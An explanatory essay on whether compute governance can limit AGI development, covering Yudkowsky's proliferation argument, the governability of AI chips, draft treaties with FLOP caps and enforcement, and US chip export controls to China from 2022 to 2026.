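# Whether compute controls and nonproliferation regimes can hold as AGI training costs fall

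## Why AI can be controlled through chips

Compute governance is the control of artificial intelligence through the hardware that runs it. Governments can count the specialised chips that AI developers use, decide who may buy them, or limit what their owners may do with them. The United States, for example, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. More ambitious proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable human. They aim to keep AGI in few hands, or to stop anyone from building it before researchers know how to make it safe.

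### Whether states could stop AGI from spreading

The best-known argument that such schemes cannot hold is in *AGI Ruin* (2022), by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. Yudkowsky observes that GPUs, the graphics processors on which most AI work runs, are everywhere, and that researchers keep improving their algorithms and publishing them. Over time, then, actors with a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power can reach AGI. He estimates that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so too, but he gives no calculation for either number.

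Yudkowsky concludes that if every powerful developer agreed to hold back, they would only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide. It also wouldn't help for a cautious developer to build something weak and safe, because somebody else would later build something stronger. So, in his view, while only one or a few actors have AGI, one of them must use an aligned system (one that reliably does what its builders intend) for a "pivotal use", an act big enough to prevent everyone else from building an unaligned one. His example, which he says he does not advocate, is burning all the GPUs.

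The regulatory counterargument starts from an exception Yudkowsky himself makes, that states have some power over hardware, and perhaps a little over research, and can use it without AGI. In 2020, *AI Chips*, a report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued that software, datasets and algorithms are poor targets for controls, which shifts attention to hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) developed this into a full case. MIRI has since made a version of it in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), which describes the power to restrain AI as one that governments have now but could lose as chips spread, methods improve and developers release dangerous models. This is close to Yudkowsky's view of where things are heading. The disagreement is over how fast they are heading there and how much governments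 can do about it.

Controls of this kind come in two forms. In a denial regime, one state or bloc keeps a technology from named rivals while continuing to use it. The usual example is the American chip rules against China. A universal regime binds every participant, including the leading states, as Barnett's proposed ban on training above a set size would.

### What a training run needs

A trained AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, its weights. Whoever has the weights can run the model and modify it. Training finds the weights. The developer starts with more or less arbitrary values, feeds in enormous quantities of text or other data, and repeatedly measures how badly the model predicts that data and adjusts all the weights slightly to improve its predictions. Each adjustment takes a vast number of multiplications and additions, which AI chips such as Nvidia's GPUs and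 Google's TPUs are designed to do in parallel.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation by a computer. A model's training compute is the total FLOP its developer uses to produce it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares that total to the distance a car has travelled; the FLOP a chip can perform per second is then like the car's speed. People in the field use "compute" for both the machines and the arithmetic, which causes a fair amount of confusion.

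The speed of AI chips is usually measured against Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of AI progress, gives the H100's marketed rating as about 15,800, which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. That works out to about 10^15 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research institute, converts other chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds on 8-bit numbers. For example, a million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy because real performance can differ from a chip's specifications.

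How long a run takes follows from a simple division:

time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × speed of one chip × fraction of that speed achieved)

Developers buy or rent chips by the tens of thousands because training a large model with far fewer would take years, and competitors would overtake it within a year. President Biden's 2023 executive order made developers report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the government, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. If the chips achieve a third of their peak speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 9,500 years on one H100, nine and a half years on a thousand, a little under six months on 20,000, and five weeks on 100,000.

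The chips also have to work together. Each handles part of the data or part of the model, and they must exchange results before the next adjustment to the weights. Developers therefore join them with very fast links into a cluster, a set of AI chips that can work on one training run. They normally put the whole cluster in one place because communication over distance slows training.

Inference, or running a trained model, takes far less hardware than training it, because the weights no longer change and the hardware only has to hold them in memory and process requests. Barnett says a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train can run on a cluster of only a few, while Sastry and colleagues say a single copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips. The weights of the leading open models, which anyone may download, total around a terabyte and fit on a portable hard drive.

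The world uses more computing for inference than for training, because millions of people use the models at once. Amazon's cloud business has put inference at 90% of its AI workload. Inference is easy to split up because a thousand small sites can each run their own copy of a model, but an ordinary training run cannot be divided this way.

This difference explains why the proposals concentrate on training. Sastry and colleagues give two reasons why rules on use alone would not prevent the worst harms. Regulators could not find every copy of a model, because a copy needs little hardware and thieves or insiders can steal the weights. Even a small use can also do great harm, since someone who gets one pathogen design from a model can pass it on to anyone. Barnett adds that one government cannot prove to another that it has deleted a model, because ordinary training spreads copies of the weights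 over many chips and saves more along the way, and nobody has a method for showing that all of them are gone.

### Four properties of chips

Chip controls depend on powerful models requiring many chips, and the historical record suggests that they do, at least at the frontier. Performance on the training task improves predictably as compute rises, and the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months for thirteen years, a 350-million-fold increase. Chips got cheaper far more slowly, so most of the growth came from spending on bigger clusters.

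Sastry and colleagues then argue that four properties of chips make them governable. Several of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, which has a stake in how governments regulate AI. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call suspicion for that reason healthy in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, their own summary of the report. The properties themselves are easy enough to check.

Large clusters are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. The buildings that house such clusters can cover several football fields and need permits and a high-capacity grid connection. Most are visible to satellites, though an owner could hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial plant. Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden in that way. Finding a data centre doesn't show what its computers are doing.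 Most large data centres hold general-purpose computers, and telling an AI training run from other work takes the owner's cooperation or some form of monitoring.

Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds them can keep others from using them, if necessary by unplugging them. While one customer uses a chip's capacity, nobody else can use that same capacity, and even a hacker who breaks in loses access once the owner notices. Ideas and data are not excludable in this way. Once a researcher has published a method, anyone can copy it almost for free, and taking down the original doesn't stop this. In the 1970s, for example, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

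Computing power is also quantifiable. An inspector can count a cluster's chips, look up their speed, memory and connections, and work out whether the cluster could complete a training run of a given size. Pistillo and colleagues add that developers can estimate a model's training compute before they start and that others can verify it afterwards. The early estimate is useful for a law that has to apply before harm occurs. People are much harder to measure. Citation counts are a poor guide to who will make the next advance, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may track or direct its researchers.

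Lastly, very few companies can make the chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. It depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines made only by ASML, in the Netherlands, and on fast memory made mostly by three firms. American controls have cut Huawei off from TSMC, so its chips come from a separate supply chain. They made up about 6% of AI chips in 2025.

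Sastry and colleagues rate the other ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on the same four properties. The ratings are their judgement and are not based on measurements.

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| People | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
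| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The last row has a high mark for concentration because only tens of organisations build frontier models. This concentration limits who can make a model, but it does not help control one once its weights are on the internet.

Chip ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. By country, Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts 72% of the capacity delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. This looks encouraging for regulators, since a handful of firms under one jurisdiction own most of the capacity they would need to monitor.

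Shares can mislead, though, because a training run needs a certain number of chips, whatever percentage of the world's stock that is. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. One per cent of that is more than 150,000, which exceeds Barnett's upper figure for training a frontier model. A tracking system that found 99% of the world's chips could therefore still miss enough for a frontier run. The missing chips would have to be under common control, however, and under present methods mostly in the same place.

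### The condition on which the controls depend

Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are a good way to control AI when a given ability takes a lot of compute, compute is expensive, and using a lot of it requires a large data centre. They acknowledge that all three conditions are slowly weakening. Better algorithms get the same ability from fewer operations, better chips perform more operations per dollar, and new methods may let developers spread one training run over several smaller sites.

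Proponents of compute controls argue that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls, but the frontier keeps rising and requires more hardware. As long as more compute produces better models, the best ones should come from a small number of developers whom states can regulate. This is a reasonable argument about who will lead, but Yudkowsky is worried about a fixed level of ability. If a particular ability is enough to destroy the world, the fifth actor to reach it is as dangerous as the first, even if the leader is far ahead by then, unless the leader's stronger systems can somehow protect everyone else.

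For a universal regime, the matter comes down to hidden compute, the AI chips that the authorities have not located or do not monitor. The controls hold only while dangerous training needs more computing than anyone can gather unseen. As a formula:

C > N × s × u × T

C is the least compute that a violator, using the best methods available to it, needs to train a dangerous model. N is the number of hidden chips it can use in a single run, s is the peak speed of each chip, u is the fraction of that speed the chips achieve, and T is how long the violator is willing to continue the run. With 10,000 hidden H100s running at a third of peak speed for one year, N × s × u × T comes to about 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order. Those chips would be less than 0.1% of the world's stock and would draw about 13 megawatts before cooling, roughly what ten thousand American homes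 use. If better methods cut the compute needed to train the same model tenfold, 1,000 chips would be enough, and Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

The test is harder to pass under a denial regime, because N includes every chip the rival state can buy, smuggle, rent or make at home, whether or not it could hide them.

Governments can act on both sides of the inequality. Tracking chips keeps N down. Keeping C up is more awkward because it means restricting research, and Barnett thinks that any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some restrictions of that sort. Nobody knows the value of C, because developers do not know what a model will be able to do before they train it. Barnett argues for acting early because a government might discover the threshold only after somebody had crossed it.

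## What strategy papers and treaty drafts would restrict

A rule on AI computing must specify whom it binds, what it measures, where the limit is, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach. Since 2023, researchers, executives and campaigners have drafted several sets of such rules, some as complete treaties. Nearly all would work by controlling chips. Their limits on the size of a training run differ by a factor of a thousand, and the drafters disagree about whether the leading states would ever keep to a limit.

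### Keeping chips and models from rogue actors

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose the lightest restrictions on the great powers. They expect a voluntary moratorium on superintelligence (AI far better than humans in nearly every domain) to fail, because militaries want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger the halt, and because neither side could verify that the other had stopped. So they aim their nonproliferation rules at "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They hope China would join in, since neither the US nor China gains if such a group gets advanced chips.

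Under these rules, anyone selling high-end AI chips would apply for a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Firms with a good record could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move. Existing agencies would administer the rules, including the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls for the US Commerce Department. Officers would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras would show that the declared chips were still there. Anyone caught with unauthorised chips would face fines, prosecution or a ban on further purchases. Owners would have to scrap old chips under supervision to prevent secret resale. Chips would also report their rough location, to supplement the inspections.

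The rules for models are looser. Companies would guard their weights well enough to stop terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, but the paper calls it implausible that they could keep out a superpower's spies. Doing so would take years and require companies to remove Chinese nationals, who make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most American AI companies. The paper treats publication as a greater danger than espionage, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. It proposes an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. For models offered as a service, it proposes filters on dangerous requests, identity checks for researchers who need hazardous abilities, and mandatory government testing.

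Their case for concentrating on chips rests largely on a correlation of over 95% between a model's training compute and its scores on standard tests. They conclude that export controls substantially limit what rogue actors can do. Like the general case for compute controls, the correlation is better evidence about who will lead in AI than about what terrorists could do, since they only need a model good enough to design a pathogen.

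States would deter one another with a threat that Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tries to win dominance by building superintelligence, its rivals are in danger whether it keeps control of the system or loses it, so they can be expected to sabotage the project first. Their methods would range from spying and secret tampering with training data or chips to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, and finally missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the situation between the superpowers and needs no treaty, only a shared understanding. They add that nobody can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, and that an underground one would take three to five times as long to build, with plenty of chances for sabotage along the way.

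Sabotage enforces a limit only roughly, because the limit in this scheme is whatever a rival finds intolerable. Hendrycks and colleagues count defining escalation thresholds among the "wicked" problems that have no clean technical answer. To reduce the risk of mistakes, they want data centres far from cities and enough openness for states to tell a superintelligence project from an ordinary chatbot service.

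Sabotage also depends on spies finding the target, which is harder when cheaper training makes projects smaller. The standoff isn't meant to last for decades. The paper suggests that AI systems could one day inspect code on site and report only whether it breaks the rules, which might help once development needs less hardware or fewer central sites.

### Caps with licences beneath them

A compute cap would bind the leading states too. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), drafted at Conjecture, a London AI company, would require member states to ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. Developers in the regulated range would have to show safeguards such as outside audits, information security and predictions of dangerous abilities. The ban covers possession and use as well as development, so on a plain reading it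 would also outlaw existing models above the limit, including GPT-4. The treaty would ban AGI regardless of its training compute.

Miotti's draft leaves most of the enforcement for later. States would report their own large concentrations of chips, accept inspections of them, and negotiate an international agency to carry out the inspections. They would also keep tested plans for stopping a training run and report suspected violators to the UN Security Council. The draft defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do much of their training on shorter ones, so a developer could argue that its run did not count.

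In 2024 the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a three-phase plan for policymakers. The first phase, on safety, centres on a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, to give researchers time to learn how to build them safely.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes a much higher limit on training, for example 10^27 FLOP, ten times the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order. He would also limit inference to 10^20 FLOP per second, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. The US executive branch would first ask companies to stop any new training run that might exceed the limit. The request would cover companies based in the United States, doing business there or using chips manufactured there. Licensing would follow within about a year.

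The United States would be telling other countries that its pause might end if they refused to pause too. That threat is awkward for anyone who thinks the race also endangers Americans. The clause on chips also covers less than it appears to, because TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan. An effective order would have to cover American-designed chips wherever they were made.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes building some of the enforcement into the hardware. For example, some chips would connect only to other chips on an approved list, which caps the size of a cluster. Others would perform a licensed amount of training and then stop until the owner gets new permission. If the licensed amounts were small, a regulator could change the terms in the middle of a run. Regulators could also use such chips to tighten limits as methods improved, at least for owners who had not bypassed the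 lock.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of the treaty proposals made since 2023, recommends a more permissive option: a compute threshold above which development may continue under rigorous oversight. The paper's announcement, *New AI safety treaty paper out*, says this oversight would include audits of the models and of information security.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). All four authors work at MIRI, including Barnett, who later wrote *The Closing Window*. They start from the premise that superintelligence built with present methods would lead to human extinction. Yudkowsky restated this premise in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares. In *AGI Ruin*, he had objected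 that a general halt only postpones the deadline. Scher and colleagues want to postpone it for as long as researchers need to solve the safety problems, possibly decades.

The agreement is meant to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next actor would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two powers would therefore lead a coalition and press everyone else to join. Countries that stayed out would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Taiwan, whose status makes it hard to sign treaties, could declare itself bound, as it has done with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

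The rules on training have three limits:

- Any training run above 10^24 FLOP is illegal.
- Post-training, the further training of a finished model, is illegal above 10^23 FLOP. This limit also covers any new training of a model that existed before the agreement.
- Runs above 10^22 FLOP need advance approval and monitoring.

A developer planning a run in the monitored band would hand over the code, give inspectors supervised access to the data and estimate the total FLOP. One American and one Chinese inspector, both physically present, would have to approve the run in writing. A technical body could then ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model's abilities looked worrying. The body would count FLOP as 16-bit equivalents or as operations performed, whichever is higher, which closes the gap in Miotti's definition. It could grant exemptions, for example for medical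 technology or self-driving cars.

Each state would have 120 days to find every chip cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a declared, monitored facility. Owners would keep their chips, though those with small clusters might have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely. The state would update its register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before any chip moved. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction. Monitoring would also cover chip factories, and the coalition could cap their annual output.

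The 16-chip threshold is meant to make the training limits hard to reach undetected. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and chips running at half their peak speed. An unregistered owner of 16 H100s would then need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the monitored band starts, and two years to reach 10^24, where the main ban starts. The post-training limit of 10^23 is easier to break, since the same chips would reach it in about 73 days.

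Larger clusters are a bigger problem if their owners hide them. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be hard to find. On their assumptions, 1,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in 12 days and 100 would do so in four months, so a cluster that inspectors could plausibly miss is big enough to break the ban. To find hidden clusters, they rely on sales records, police work, foreign intelligence, interviews with technicians, and whistleblowers, who would get legal protection and asylum abroad.

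### What would follow a breach

A state that suspected another of cheating could ask for an explanation, due within five days, and then for a challenge inspection. The accused state would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the coalition's Executive Council, which would at first consist only of the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection by consensus. Read literally, this rule would let either country veto an inspection on its own soil or block a formal finding that it had broken the agreement. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries gather their own intelligence and by giving both everything the inspectors learn.

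Force would be the last resort, normally after trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Any member could then sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its hardware without the Council's permission. It would have to publish its aim and the conditions for stopping, and it could not use the operation to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review the attack afterwards, again by consensus.

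So between the two leaders, enforcement comes close to MAIM, and differs mainly in having a measurable trigger. The draft presumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence, and credible evidence of such an aim justifies force. Together, these clauses could let one state attack another over a training run of 10^24 FLOP, which costs around a million dollars, provided that the attack was necessary and proportionate.

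Scher and colleagues cite precedents such as Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. They say these show that such measures are possible but don't show that they work.

The draft also covers withdrawal. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and sanctions did not stop its weapons programme. A departing state would have to give 12 months' notice and in that time surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. It is hard to see why a state leaving to build superintelligence would comply. Its authors mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's data centres, but left them out of the text.

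*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same numerical limits but a different governance structure. An international agency would run it under a council of 15, with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. A majority could order an inspection or confirm a lower limit, so no single power could block either. If the agency failed to answer a request for a monitored run within 30 days, the run could go ahead. Removing the veto would require the United States and China to accept that other states could outvote them on their own security.

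Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is ready for any of this. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, keeps the same limits but proposes reaching them in stages. The two governments would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and would start tracking their own chips. They would then tell each other about major training runs in advance. Binding limits would come only after they had tested the inspection methods together.

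### Why the limits lie far below today's frontier

MIRI's ban would stop many training runs of the kind developers already carry out. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and about 30 had passed 10^25. People could keep using these models, because many have public weights and nobody could enforce a ban on their use. The lower limit on post-training is meant to prevent anyone from improving them much further.

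MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* treats training compute as a proxy for a model's ability, which developers cannot know in advance. The proxy is imperfect because better data or algorithms can make a smaller run produce a better model, and because nobody understands well how much post-training or heavier use of inference adds.

Larger training runs reduce a model's error on its training task by predictable amounts, but these predictions also cannot show how much compute a dangerous model needs. The error by itself is a poor guide to what the model can do in the world, and the predictions hold only while algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI therefore describes its limit as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough for superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement starts.

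MIRI wants a wide safety margin because it thinks the danger could be near. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological weapons, and OpenAI was planning an automated AI researcher for March 2028. MIRI compares the situation to that of a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead but not how far, and who ought to brake.

The margin is also smaller than it looks, because MIRI expects an agreement to take a year or two to come into force. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP at that point would match one of 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP when MIRI wrote. That range includes two strong open models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 and gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. MIRI thinks the recent fall has been faster than threefold. The limit could therefore be close to a freeze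 rather than a step backwards.

Limits below the current maximum have precedents, such as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the United States and other powers scrap dozens of large warships. Low limits are harder to police, though, because a run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips is much less noticeable than one of 10^26 on 100,000. MIRI says that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s, but it gave this consideration little weight.

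A low limit gives protection in a declared facility, because inspectors can see what is running. But a violator with 1,000 hidden H100s can ignore the limit and, on MIRI's assumptions, perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year.

### What happens when training gets cheaper

The proposals differ most in how they would respond to better methods.

| Proposal | Whom it binds | Limits | Who checks | After a breach | When training gets cheaper |
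|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Chip sellers and owners, AI companies | Who may hold chips, weights and dangerous services | Export officers; rival states' spies | Fines, prosecution, supply bans; sabotage between states | AI inspectors might help |
| Miotti | States that join | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, regulation above 10^21 | States themselves, later an agency | Report to the UN Security Council | Yearly review, with lower limits expected |
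| Aguirre | Companies with American ties, then other countries | 10^27 FLOP for training, 10^20 FLOP per second for inference | American regulators, helped by chip features | Chips could stop working | Regulators could license smaller amounts |
| Scher and colleagues | All states, led by the US and China | Ban above 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training), monitoring above 10^22, registration above 16 H100-equivalents | Technical body, American and Chinese inspectors | Sanctions, seizure of chips, sabotage, military strikes | Lower limits, which either power can veto; research bans |
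| If Anyone Builds It | All states, under a council of 15 | The same | International agency | Protective action by members | Lower limits by majority vote; research bans |

Miotti's yearly conference would always be adjusting to progress that had already happened. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical body lower the limits immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either power could withhold approval. They present the consensus requirement as protection against pressure to loosen the rules, but it would make it just as hard to tighten a limit that has become too loose.

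Lower limits also bring more people under the rules. Scher and colleagues note that if training costs fell threefold each year, the size of cluster that inspectors must watch would shrink at the same rate, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try, so their draft restricts research into better training methods as well as training itself.

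Plan A, a proposal discussed in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, includes a fallback in case production of consumer hardware heads toward about twice its current level. Governments could issue a fixed number of tradable permits for consumer chips, require designs that cannot train AI, or combine the two by limiting only the old designs. These measures address the worry that one actor might gather the equivalent of 5 to 10% of all the consumer hardware of 2026 without anyone noticing. The post replies that consumer computing is not growing exponentially the way AI computing is. But a trigger based on production would not respond to better training methods, which could make a dangerous training run possible with the same number of consumer chips.

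## US chip export controls from 2022 to 2026

The treaty drafts assume that governments will keep up a costly policy for years, in some cases decades. The American controls on AI chips for China are the closest thing to a test of that assumption. They have been in place since October 2022, under two presidents and through several reversals. They should be easier to sustain than a treaty because, as a denial regime, they don't require China's consent or limit American AI developers, and most of the cost falls on a few chip companies that lose sales.

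### How an export rule works

For export controls, US officials mainly measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score, so a maker can't change the score by quoting speed for a different number length. Officials have also used other measures, such as how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips and how fast it reads its memory.

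Anyone sending a chip that scores above a set threshold to a listed country needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Most of these chips come from Taiwan, but the United States claims jurisdiction over foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Since October 2023, shipping such chips to a company headquartered in China has also required a licence, wherever the company takes delivery.

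The review policy determines how officials treat a licence application. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the exporter persuades them otherwise. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its merits. When BIS moved one group of chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year, because companies seldom apply when they expect to be refused. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) changed little else in the existing controls. The chips still required a licence, but exports that had been effectively banned became possible.

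Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS can make such a change by issuing a final rule without advance notice, public comment, or a vote in Congress. The January rule took effect the day it was published. This speed helps BIS close loopholes, but it makes controls just as easy to loosen.

### Chips built to fit the rules

On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and some of the equipment for making the chips (*Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). The stated purpose was to keep China from buying or making chips critical for military advantage.

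Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if it both scored at least 4,800 points and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded by making two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, with links that ran at 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 kept the H100's full score of 15,800. Slower links delay large training runs, but programmers can work around much of the delay. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

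BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the link speed from the test. It also began to count performance density (the score divided by the chip's area), so that chipmakers could not avoid the controls by selling several small chips instead of one large one. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) described the package as an effort to close loopholes. The new rules extended the licence requirement to around 40 countries, to make it harder for buyers in China to get chips through neighbouring countries.

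The revised rule covered chips of moderate density that scored 2,400 points or more. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368. It has about 15% of the H100's computing speed, which makes it a poor chip for training, but its memory is faster than the H100's, and memory speed matters a great deal when a company runs a finished model for its users.

| Chip | TPP (approx.) | Position of buyers in China |
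|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H800 | 15,800 | Made for China; legal until October 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | Made for China; no licence needed until April 2025; licences available from August 2025 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 15,800 | Presumption of denial until January 2026, then case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | The same |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | Presumption of denial |

Any numerical limit encourages companies to design around it, and a training limit in a treaty would too. Each time, the regulators needed a year or more to respond, and Nvidia sold its chips in the meantime. Their new rules still reduced the computing speed of the chips Chinese companies could buy, from the full speed of the best American product with the H800 to a seventh of it with the H20.

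In December 2024 BIS extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and to more chip-making equipment. It also claimed jurisdiction over more foreign-made goods, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). Up to this point, every revision had tightened the controls.

### Two reversals in 2025

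A week before President Biden left office in January 2025, BIS issued its most ambitious rule, the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced chips to almost every country and sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips with few restrictions, most other countries faced caps on their total imports, and China and other countries under US arms embargoes stayed barred. It was also the first US rule to control exports of model weights. The weight controls covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and exempted open-weight models, which anyone could already download.

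The Biden administration wrote the AI Diffusion Rule to keep chips from leaking to China through third countries and to keep the largest data centres in the United States and allied states. In May 2025, two days before companies had to begin complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) objected that it would burden American companies and insult the many friendly countries in the middle tier. BIS promised a replacement but did not produce one for eighteen months.

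In April 2025 the administration began requiring Nvidia to get a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. In July the administration promised to grant the licences. In August Nvidia and AMD, the second-largest American maker of AI chips, agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the July reversal to trade talks in which Washington wanted Chinese rare-earth magnets. He also said the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers addicted to American technology.

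Few H20s reached China even then. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the chip, which the company denied, and discouraged local firms from buying it.

### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

In December 2025 Trump announced that he had agreed with Xi Jinping, China's president, to let Nvidia sell the H200 to Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the sales. The H200 is almost seven times as fast as the H20. It has the same TPP as the H100, with more and faster memory.

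BIS turned the announcement into a rule on 15 January 2026. Case-by-case review now applies to chips that score below 21,000 points and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, provided they were already on sale in the United States. The government set these limits to fit existing chips, just above AMD's MI325X, which scores about 20,900. In 2022 and 2023, Nvidia had instead designed chips to fit under the government's limits.

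To get case-by-case review, an exporter has to meet a list of conditions:

- Sales to China must not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips meant for American users.
- Total shipments of a product to China, measured in TPP, must stay at or below half of what American customers have received since the product launched.
- The chips must not serve military or intelligence users, and such users must not get remote access.
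- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of the foreign companies that will rent the chips if they come from China, Russia or six other named places.
- A buyer that rents out the chips must not pass on models trained on them to anyone missing from the licence.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment.

The last condition routes chips made in Taiwan through US customs on their way to China. This lets the government collect its 25% as an import tariff, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

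These conditions protect American supply better than they control what happens in China. The laboratory can easily check in the United States that a chip is no faster than the exporter claims. Enforcing the rules on military use and trained models depends mostly on documents from the buyer, although BIS promises to check the exporter's claims routinely. A buyer could secretly share a model's weights, and American officials would have no obvious way to find out. The cap, set at half of American sales, is cumulative and applies to each product separately, so a chip that has sold well in the United States for two years has a large export allowance.

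BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China, so a Chinese internet company had some chance of getting a license for H200s in Shanghai but little chance of getting one for the same chips in Malaysia.

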